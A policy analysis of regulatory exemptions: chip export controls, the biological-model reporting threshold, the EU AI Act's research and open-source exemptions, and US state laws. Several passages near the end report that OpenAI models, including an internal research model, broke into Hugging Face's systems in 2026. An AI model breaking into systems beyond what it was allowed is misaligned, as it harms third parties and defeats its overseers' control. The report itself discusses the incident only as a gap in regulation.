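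The exemption for consumer chips seems to have been only a modest loophole for frontier training. The consumer label did little to prevent misuse, but gaming cards lack much of what makes data-centre chips useful for this work. That depends on the limits of the hardware, and better methods for training across slow links would make gaming cards more useful without any change in the rules.

### Tighter rules and licensed sales, 2025–2026

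In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it harder to claim that a chip is not for data centres. Its rule, summarised in a later notice (BIS, 2026), requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest category. They can overcome the presumption in three ways, which rely on designers or packaging companies that BIS has approved or that meet its criteria. One test is whether the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which a packaging company can estimate from the chip itself. A Chinese designer can therefore no longer avoid the strictest category just by telling a factory in Taiwan that it is ordering a graphics chip.

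In April 2025 the US government added a limit on memory speed, reportedly 1,400 gigabytes a second, when it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. In August Nvidia introduced a second version of the RTX 5090 D, with its memory speed reduced from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes a second, which suggests that the new limit also applied to gaming cards. A memory-speed limit works whatever the card is called, and memory speed matters more for AI than raw arithmetic does.

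Licensed sales became easier on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of denial for some data-centre chips going to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the ceiling for exempt consumer chips.

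Unlike the consumer category, this is an authorised exemption. BIS decides on each application, and the seller must meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- A laboratory in the United States, independent of both seller and buyer, must test samples of the chips.
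- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

Laboratory tests can establish what a chip does but not how the buyer will use it, so BIS relies on the buyer's screening and the seller's certificate that no military use is involved. BIS may also have a conflict of interest, because the US government collects fees on AI chips sold to China and so has a reason to approve more sales. Representative Gregory Meeks challenged the legality of these fees in December (Shilov 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

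Other changes in 2026 concerned Chinese companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance confirming that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. These companies could still rent chips owned by others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this from 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China.

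Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting chips among them. The rule also narrowed the ways factories can overcome the presumption about advanced chips, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The distinction between data-centre and other chips remains. The new control covers only chips on the restricted list, so a data centre full of exempt gaming cards would apparently fall outside it.

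The November rule also created an exemption based on use, which waives the licence requirement for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as other AI models, and some recent ones have a similar design to language models. A Chinese company could rent several thousand chips for its shopping site and train other models on them at night. The rule also covers later changes of use, so the operator would then need a licence, but it would have to notice the change before it could apply for one. This exemption looks easier to abuse than the one for gaming cards, because the user gets data-centre chips with all their memory and links.

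### China's exemption for public technology

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, publishing a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

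Public status is much easier to verify than purpose, since anyone can check whether a model is available for download. It doesn't depend on capability, so the rules could treat two equally powerful models differently because only one had been published. A developer might be able to gain the exemption by publishing a model before exporting it, unless the final rules treat publication as an export that needs a licence.

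However, a developer that publishes its technology gives it to competitors as well as to the intended customer, which should discourage companies from using the exemption to sell their most valuable secrets. This deterrent does much less to prevent misuse, one of the ministry's stated aims, because a dangerous model is at least as dangerous when everybody has it. American export law has a similar exclusion for published information and software, and the EU regulates some open-source models more lightly. The usual defence of such exemptions is that controlling something already public achieves nothing. That argument is sound for technology that became public before the rule, but weaker for future releases, which a government could still prevent.

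## The lower reporting threshold for biological models, 2023–2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers therefore had reason to keep their models out of the biological category, whereas chip sellers gained by getting a chip into the consumer category. Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn patterns in them much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

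### Why biology had a lower number

The order does not explain the figure of 10^23, but its other provisions make it fairly clear that the worry was biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the order mentions them in its sections on testing, reporting, federal data and consumer protection. It distinguished chatbots, which might help a malicious person gather information, from biological design tools, which might help them design a pathogen or toxin.

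A single threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed all the design tools known when Biden signed the order. The largest had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, which was roughly as many as the 2020 language model GPT-3 and less than 1/150 of the threshold.

### What developers had to report

The order did not restrict training or release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, and required reports on:

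- current and planned training, and how the developer protected it from intruders;
- who owned and held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to find a model's dangerous abilities, including any that would make biological weapons easier to obtain.

Both thresholds were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order's wording also might have let developers of biological models avoid reporting. It required reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and are useful in a wide range of contexts. Few biological models fit that description. A company with a large protein model could have argued that protein data was not "broad"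 and that it therefore did not have to report at any level of compute. This was probably not the best reading, because the thresholds applied to "any model" above them and the biological clause would otherwise have covered almost nothing.

Commerce published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It would have required developers to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including those planned for the next six months. The draft rule did not contain the biological threshold. Commerce said in an explanatory note that a "separate survey" would cover biological models above 10^23 operations, which kept the threshold but put off the decision on how to apply it. The draft also defined "company" to include universities and research centres, which produce most of the publicly documented biological models.

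President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), before Commerce had issued a final rule. The lower threshold had lasted less than 15 months. Commerce had promised to keep developers' information confidential, and there seems to be no public record of whether any developer reported a biological model.

### What "primarily" could mean

A training run of 2 × 10^24 operations was 20 times the biological threshold and one-fiftieth of the general one, so the developer had to report it only if the data was "primarily" biological. That word most naturally means more than half, but the order did not define it or specify what to measure.

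Suppose a developer has 3 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens of protein sequences. (A token is the unit of data a model processes, such as part of a word or one amino acid in a protein.) In the first stage of training, the model processes all the data once. In the second stage, it processes the protein data three more times, because the developer has no new protein data to use. The total is 7 trillion tokens, 4 trillion of them biological. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 48 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^24 operations.

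| What the developer counts | Biological share | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens in the dataset | 25 percent | No |
| Operations in the whole run | 57 percent | Yes |
| Operations in the first stage only | 25 percent | No |
| The second stage as a separate run of 8.6 × 10^23 operations | 100 percent | Yes |

The order's wording gave some support to the first two methods. Its reference to "data" suggested looking at the dataset, but it set the threshold in operations. Counting only the first stage is harder to defend, because the order covered any model "that was trained" with enough compute, which suggests adding the stages together. Commerce's draft rule, by contrast, applied to each "training run", defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If Commerce had used the same definition for biological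 models, the second stage might have counted as a separate run.

Counting each stage separately can make a model reportable when counting all operations together does not. If the model reread the protein data only once, biological data would account for 40 percent of all operations, and the developer would not have to report the run as a whole. But the second stage would still have used 2.9 × 10^23 operations on protein data alone.

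Two organisations can also split the training stages between them. About one in five of the models in a later survey were fine-tuned versions of existing ones. If a university bought a text model and trained it further on proteins, the order had no rule on whether the seller's operations counted towards the university's total, or whether the seller's text reduced the biological share of the university's training data.

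Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe AI, raised a related problem in its response to the draft rule, *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. If one model's training data is 60 percent biological and another's is 40 percent biological but twice as large, the second model has learned from a third more biological data, yet only the first is "primarily" biological. The group suggested either a fixed percentage or a limit on the total amount of biological data, and admitted that both were imperfect.

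A fixed percentage would have settled the meaning of "primarily", but a developer could still have got below it by adding text, as in the earlier example of the chemical model. A limit on the total amount of biological data would have prevented this. Encode Justice worried that such a limit would quickly go out of date as model designs improved. The limit would also have covered many general-purpose models trained on a lot of biological data, which may be an advantage.

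Few developers would have added text just to avoid a report. If the share is measured in operations, the developer of a purely biological run of 10^24 operations would have to use at least another 10^24 on text. That would cost millions of dollars, far more than the paperwork. Choosing a convenient way of counting, however, would cost nothing. Some developers would also have left the category unintentionally, because they wanted a model that handled both language and biology.

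### Which models crossed 10^23

The research group Epoch AI tried to find out which models the lower threshold would cover. For *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published in early 2024, it gathered models from the scientific literature, benchmark leaderboards and popular download sites. It recorded the data and purpose of nearly 100 and, where it could, estimated the operations used to train them.

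Only one model in the survey, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, was clearly both biological and above 10^23. Its training used about six times the threshold amount of compute. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it, so an American reporting duty would probably not have applied to them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

Galactica, a language model for science, had also used more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included large protein and gene databases, but most of it was text, so Epoch AI thought the biological threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI also considered a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations, which would typically read about 10 trillion tokens. The main public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, or 1.4 trillion tokens at an average of 200 amino acids each. If the developer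 added all of these sequences, proteins would make up only about 12 percent of the data. The model would spend roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations on proteins, 12 times the biological threshold, and the developer would not have to report it.

Training compute for biological models had been growing 8- to 10-fold each year, which suggested that many would soon cross 10^23. But in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov looked at more than 360 models in 2025 and found that this growth had slowed after 2021.

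Two American models crossed the threshold by a wide margin. ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, has 98 billion parameters and used more than 10^24 operations, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. Its training data covered 2.78 billion proteins, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3 a milestone AI model for biology*. Evo 2, a DNA model, used about twice as many operations as ESM3, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. The run in the example above was the same size, but Evo 2 was trained almost entirely on DNA, so it would have met almost any definition of "primarily". Its developers released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

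| Model | Training operations | Main data | Covered by the 10^23 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Protein sequences | By size and data, but developed in China |
| Galactica | Over 10^23 | Mostly text | Probably not |
| ESM3 | Over 10^24 | Protein sequence, structure and function | Probably |
| Evo 2 | About 2 × 10^24 | DNA | Yes, while the order was in force |

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* added 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch searched academic databases, used language models to sort through about 34,000 papers, and checked the 72 most notable models by hand. It found compute figures for only a small fraction of the models, and the highest were around 10^24 operations. It knew little about the models drug companies train for their own use, so more models may have crossed the 10^23 reporting threshold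 than anyone has counted.

### Data that isn't a sequence

The lower threshold applied to sequence data, but biological models increasingly learn from other kinds of data too. ESM3 handles the sequence, structure (three-dimensional shape) and function of proteins together, according to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*. Its developer could at least have argued that structure and function data, though biological, are not sequence data and so lower the share of sequence data in the training set, just as text does.

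Models of gene expression are a clearer example of the same problem. Their data records how active each gene is in a cell, as a list of measurements rather than a sequence of letters. On a literal reading, a model trained only on such data came under the general threshold of 10^26, whatever it could do. Elsewhere the order used the broader term "omics", which it defined to include DNA, proteins and the products of a cell's chemistry. The drafters could have used that term for the lower threshold, though it would then have covered more harmless research.

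A developer can also combine a language model with a biological tool without training either on the other's data. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post by Halstead for the research organisation GovAI, describes general-purpose systems that take requests in plain language, choose a biological tool and run it. The language model in such a system might have been trained on little biological data, and the tool might have been trained with well under 10^23 operations. Neither would have met the biological threshold, although together they could be easier to misuse than the tool alone.

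### Does compute predict biological risk?

Halstead objected to the threshold mainly because nobody knew how well compute predicted the capability or risk of biological tools. These tools differ from one another much more than language models do, so a large one may be less worrying than a small one.

The evidence since then mostly supports this objection. Asimov Press put Evo 2's compute at about 150 times that of AlphaFold, the best-known tool for predicting protein structure. That implies AlphaFold used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, far below the threshold. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026* described Boltz-1, an open model that roughly matched the newer AlphaFold 3 with a quarter of the compute. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* cited a benchmarking study in which specialised models predicted gene expression better than general-purpose DNA models. Epoch AI's 2026 survey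 concluded that data quantity and quality seemed to limit the field more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for misuse.

Some evidence suggests that biological models improve with more compute. xTrimoPGLM-100B did better on most benchmarks than a smaller protein model, and ESM3's developers, who had a commercial interest in saying so, reported that larger models in their series had learned more biology. Compute probably does help when developers scale up one kind of model. But a single threshold would apply to all biological models, and compute is a much poorer guide to how different kinds compare.

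*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns risk levels according to a model's dangerous capabilities, who can access it, and how serious the consequences of misuse would be. It rates protein design tools as a moderate risk in general, but more concerning when users can also have the designs made in a laboratory. Regulators can't tell from a count of training operations who can access a model or whether those users can have its designs made.

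The threshold could still have helped the government decide, with little effort, which models to examine more closely. Information about the risks of biological models is scarce. Only 2.5 percent of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were frontier language models. About 95 percent of frontier language models had safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models. The government would have learned little about the hundreds of smaller tools from reports on ESM3 and Evo 2. A lower threshold would have covered more of them, but also burdened many university groups whose work, according to Halstead, mostly carries limited risk.

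### Controls on the most sensitive data

A government could regulate particular data instead of the models trained on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels according to how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level would contain the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Researchers who wanted data from the middle levels would have to identify themselves and accept monitoring. For data from the top levels, they would need approval for their project and would have to work inside a secure computing system, from which they could not remove the data.

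The case for this approach rests partly on past experience. Developers left some viral data out of the training sets for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. But Epoch AI warned that anyone who can download a model may be able to restore a missing ability by training it further on the right data. Leaving data out therefore works much better if the data is hard to get, which is what Bloomfield and colleagues want to ensure.

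Data controls would make the word "primarily" unnecessary. A restricted dataset would stay restricted whether it made up all of a model's training data or one part in a million, so a developer couldn't avoid the controls by adding text. The controls would also cover small models, because they wouldn't depend on the amount of compute.

Under the proposal, the scientist in charge of a project would initially classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review that classification by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and the Board or a panel of its members would review the more worrying kinds of experiment. This would take the final choice of classification away from the researcher, much as an authorised exemption does.

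The definitions are the weaker part because they depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves give that phrase as an example of vague wording in existing American research rules. They want the board to replace it with objective criteria, such as the type and quantity of data.

The proposal would also lift its restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because public health agencies need to share such data quickly. A laboratory cannot simply declare an outbreak, so this exemption would be hard to claim falsely. But it might be hard to reverse, because data that scientists share openly during an outbreak stays public afterwards.

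That problem applies to existing data in general. The proposal covers only newly created data, since governments can't recall what thousands of people have already downloaded. It would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, and it assumes that dangerous abilities come mainly from closely related data. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that models may pick up similar abilities from distantly related organisms, in which case restricting some viral data would achieve little. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if this proved true.

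Halstead preferred to start with regular government reviews of the published literature for evidence that existing tools have dangerous capabilities. He also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen every order. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, likewise suggests that governments might start with literature reviews and voluntary guidelines. Such reviews are based on what a tool can do, so the developer's choice of label or training data makes no difference. But they usually come after release, when anyone may already have a copy of the model.

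### The position in late 2026

No separate compute threshold for biological models appears to be in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026. The EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 thresholds do not distinguish between biological and other data, and Evo 2's training compute is one fifth of the EU's threshold and one fiftieth of California's. It is also doubtful whether EU law covers narrow biological models at all. The unpublished federal licensing framework that Conner described could contain a biological criterion, but outsiders cannot check. There also seems to be no prominent proposal to bring back the 10^23 threshold. Recent proposals focus on data and demonstrated capabilities instead, and the five data levels remain a proposal.

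## Research, narrow-model and security exemptions in EU and US law, 2024–2026

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 with exemptions for research, military use and open-source release. American state laws have fewer exemptions, and the framework behind the most prominent federal proposal of late 2026 lists none for research. None of these rules caps compute, but anyone drafting a cap would probably start from their definitions.

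### Exemptions in the AI Act

| Exemption | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research, Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development | A second purpose ends it |
| Work before release, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service | Does not cover tests in real-world conditions |
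| Military, defence and national security, Article 2(3) | Systems sold or used exclusively for these purposes, by governments or private companies | Does not cover a system that also has a civilian purpose |
| Open-source systems, Article 2(12) | Systems released under free and open-source licences | Does not cover high-risk uses, banned practices or uses that require disclosure to the public |
| Open-source general-purpose models, Article 53(2) | Two duties to document the model | Copyright duties and a public summary of the training data remain; no relief for models with systemic risk |

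A company does not have to apply for the research exemption or file a research plan, so it decides for itself whether to call its work research. The words "sole purpose" make the exemption narrow on paper, since a model that also earns money has a second purpose. They limit the exemption less when a company trains a model to learn something it hopes to use in a product two years later.

The exemption for work before release depends on the release date instead of the model's purpose. Every model qualifies while its developer is building it and stops qualifying once the developer sells it or puts it to use. An inspector can date a product launch much more easily than a change of intention. Developers also have one duty that can begin before launch, under Article 52, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing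 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will.

Like the exemption for submarine fuel, the military exemption lets a government take an activity out of civilian supervision by giving it a military use. The AI Act doesn't even require the government to notify a regulator. According to a recital, a developer that sells the same system to an army and to civilian customers must comply with the Act, and so must anyone who later uses a military system for civilian or police work. The military exemption mentions only AI "systems", whereas the research exemption mentions both systems and models, so it is less clear whether a general-purpose model trained for an army is exempt.

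Like the exemption for public technology in China's draft export rules, the open-source exemptions depend on conditions that outsiders can check. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with many users to ask for separate permission. Unlike the research exemption, the exemption for open models also stops applying to models that the Act presumes to pose the greatest risk. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations will normally have the same duties as one that sells access to it.

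### Large models that are not "general-purpose"

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations applies only to general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no numbers. The 2025 guidelines supply a rule of thumb, which works in steps:

1. Did training take more than 10^23 operations?
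2. Can the model generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video?
3. If both answers are yes, the model normally counts as general-purpose, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that only transcribes speech generates text but is still too narrow.
4. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the heavier duties apply.

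The Commission reasons that language is flexible enough for many tasks, while a model trained to play chess or predict the weather can do little else, however much compute it uses. The test is only indicative, so a model that fails it can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The DNA model Evo 2 is well above the figure in the first step, but it generates DNA and so falls outside the category in the second. A DNA model trained with ten times as much compute would exceed 10^25 operations and still trigger no systemic-risk duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that EU law also allows direct designation of smaller models that pose a systemic risk. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing, but not the design of organisms or toxins.

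The revoked American order of 2023 used the same figure of 10^23 for nearly the opposite purpose, as the level at which developers had to report narrow biological models. The two rules would treat four models of 2 × 10^24 operations as follows, if "primarily" biological means more than half of the data:

| Training data and output | US order of 2023 | EU guidelines of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA only | Report due | Outside the general-purpose category |
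| 60 percent DNA, 40 percent text; generates both | Report due | General-purpose |
| 40 percent DNA, 60 percent text; generates both | No report | General-purpose |
| Text only | No report | General-purpose |

A developer could have avoided the US reporting requirement by adding text to the training data, but adding enough to make the model good at language would have brought it under the EU rule. Each rule covered models that the other missed, though the two applied in different places and imposed different duties.

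The European category looks harder to exploit, at least for the models it was meant to cover. Removing language from a general-purpose model to make it count as narrow would destroy most of the model's value. Selling a language model only as a legal assistant would not make it narrow either, because the test concerns what the model can do. The rule's weakness is that it equates generality with risk. This is reasonable for harms that spread through thousands of products built on one model, but a specialised model may be dangerous because it is good at one thing.

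### Avoidance within the letter of the law

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, tried to predict how companies might get around the AI Act without breaking it. They use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and they include a strategy only if it meets three criteria:

- It complies with the letter of the law.
- It runs contrary to the law's intent in some way.
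- It makes economic sense, for example because it costs less than compliance.

The first criterion excludes false statements, so much of what Yew and colleagues describe is relabelling with an accurate label. They sort the strategies by whether a company tries to keep its business outside the Act entirely, fit into an exemption, or move a product into a category with lighter duties. The incentives are plausible. They cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 percent of development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, which makes lawful avoidance much more attractive than lying.

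They describe three ways a company could misuse the research exemption. First, it could do research under the exemption and keep the results secret, or publish them in a form nobody else can reproduce. Second, it could use research jobs and patents to keep talent and ideas away from competitors, then bring the work to market once it can easily afford to comply. Third, it could let exempt work "leak" into products, knowing that the same staff and datasets often serve both.

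The transfer of abilities from exempt research models to commercial ones matters most for a compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a research model with 3 × 10^25 operations, uses 10^24 more to generate training text with it, and then trains a commercial model on that text with 8 × 10^24. The Act's recital on counting compute would include the operations used to generate the text, which brings the commercial model's total to 9 × 10^24. That is just under the European threshold, although much of the model's ability comes from a larger model that the company never sold. It is much less clear whether a regulator could also count the research run. New York's legislature considered this problem. According to the National Law Review, the version of the state's AI law signed in December 2025 covered models produced by "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model or its output to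 train a smaller one with similar abilities.

The other two strategies have less to do with safety. The Act does not require exempt researchers to publish, and the argument that its intent includes openness relies largely on recitals and general EU policy. Secret research may harm competition without making anyone less safe. Publishing research on dangerous capabilities could even be worse than keeping it secret.

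Yew and colleagues also found that, for some products, developers have an incentive to make the product look more general. The Act treats education as a high-risk area and imposes heavy duties on AI systems intended for it. A company could reach the same pupils with fewer duties by releasing its tutoring software as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

They admit that little such avoidance has been documented, because the Act is new and companies are still working out how to respond. They rely on older cases from other fields. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under environmental rules, then imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks and tore out the rear seats afterwards. These cases show that companies exploit legal categories when doing so is profitable, but not how often AI developers will. Some attempts also failed in court,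 as when American defendants tried to stretch patent law's experimental-use exemption to cover profitable activities.

### Models kept in-house

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may fall under the AI Act. Andrš writes that this matters because companies increasingly use their models internally to develop the next ones.

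The text of the EU AI Act gives some support to the view that it covers internal use. For AI systems, the Act defines "putting into service" to include supply for a developer's own use in the EU. A recital states that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The 2025 guidelines likewise treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier legal work by Matteo Pistillo, which concluded that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, though how the duties would work in practice has not been worked out.

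There are also good arguments against it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but can't override its articles, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its internal research models. Location may also be an obstacle, since a model that staff use only in San Francisco has not obviously been put into service in the EU.

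Whether the exemption applies would depend largely on how the company uses the model. It fits if researchers only run experiments on the model. Calling it a research model is much less convincing if it writes most of the code for the company's products, and after a year of such use the phrase "before they are placed on the market" hardly describes it. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

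### How a court tested a claim of research

Whaling is an unusually clear example in international law of judges examining whether an activity labelled as research qualified as research. The International Whaling Commission set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the mid-1980s. Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, and the government decides the number and conditions. Japan used this exemption for two successive Antarctic programmes and sold the meat.

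The second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 with planned annual catches of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The earlier programme had ended with an annual target of about 400 minkes. The fleet caught 853 minkes in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, partly because protesters obstructed it. It caught 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks. By then the fleet had killed about 3,600 minkes under the programme. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's stated objectives.

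Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010 over JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic whaling programme. In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided on 31 March 2014, the judges held that a government's own view of its programme does not settle whether its whaling is for scientific research. They accepted that JARPA II could broadly be described as scientific research, but the killing also had to be "for purposes of" that research. They tested this by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives.

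By 12 votes to 4, the court held that the permits did not meet this test. Several facts counted against Japan:

- It had hardly studied whether it could replace some of the killing with other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living whales.
- It did not explain convincingly how it had chosen the sample sizes, or why it needed twice as many minkes as before.
- It kept the same objectives when the catch fell far below the target, which suggested that the research had never needed so many whales.
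- The programme had produced few results after nearly a decade and involved little cooperation with other research institutions.

The court said that selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme. It did not have to decide what Japanese officials intended, so a tribunal can reject a research label without finding bad faith.

The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II. Japan did not hunt in the Antarctic for one season, then started a new programme in late 2015 with a quota of 333 minkes a year. The quota was about 60 percent below the old target, but more than the fleet had caught in any of the old programme's last four seasons. Japan had meanwhile changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over marine living resources, so Australia could not easily sue again. It left the whaling convention in 2019, ended its Antarctic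 hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

If a company claimed the research exemption for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a court or regulator could ask similar questions, such as why a run of 10^24 would not have answered the research question and whether the papers that followed had used the large model at all. The European wording might be easier to enforce, because "sole purpose" is stricter than "for purposes of". But EU courts are not bound by the whaling judgment. Japan had also published a research plan with targets that the judges could compare with the catch, while a company using the AI Act's exemption doesn't have to write a plan. The whaling case took almost four years, and most AI models are obsolete by then.

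### Why lawmakers exempt research

There is a strong case for exempting most research. Duties designed for products fit it badly, since a laboratory may train hundreds of experimental models and discard nearly all of them. The estimated costs that Yew and colleagues cite would be trivial for a large developer, but €400,000 could use up a university group's whole budget. Such groups also do much of the independent work that regulators rely on, including finding flaws in commercial models. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train small models to misbehave to study how to stop it. A rule that made this work slow or legally risky could leave the public knowing less about AI risks.

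Exempting small-scale research also reduces protection only slightly, because very few academic projects could afford a run of 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, such a run would cost about $140 million.

The argument is weaker for the largest models. It depends on the assumption that harm begins when a model reaches customers, which is fair for a model that only produces text on a researcher's screen. But the Hugging Face break-in showed that an internal model that can act on computer networks may harm outsiders before anyone sells it. A research exemption with a compute ceiling, like the one the AI Act applies to open-source models, would protect nearly all academic work but exclude such models. Legislators would have to lower the ceiling over time if better algorithms made smaller models equally capable.

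### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) found no broad explicit exemption for universities. Universities may also meet the revenue test, because it counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, and a large university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. Such a university could have the same duties as OpenAI if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

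SB 53 has two narrower exclusions. A developer does not "deploy" a model by giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, which is the closest the law comes to a national security exemption. Models kept in-house are not exempt, and the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

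California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI hack, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason is probably the law's definition of a reportable incident. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other incidents generally have to involve a catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A model can therefore escape scrutiny without any exemption if the law defines harm too narrowly.

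New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, it exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that runs a shared computing centre for New York's universities.

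This exemption applies only when an accredited university trains the model for research, so a company can't obtain it just by calling its work research. That makes it harder to claim than the AI Act's research exemption, but a company could still pay for a university project and use the results.

A company might also take over a finished model. The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered this by treating anyone who received full rights to a model as its developer. The amended act instead defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, so a company that bought a university's model and sold it unchanged could argue that it was not a developer. The exemption has little practical effect while universities cannot afford such models, but it would matter more if public computing centres grew or training became much cheaper.

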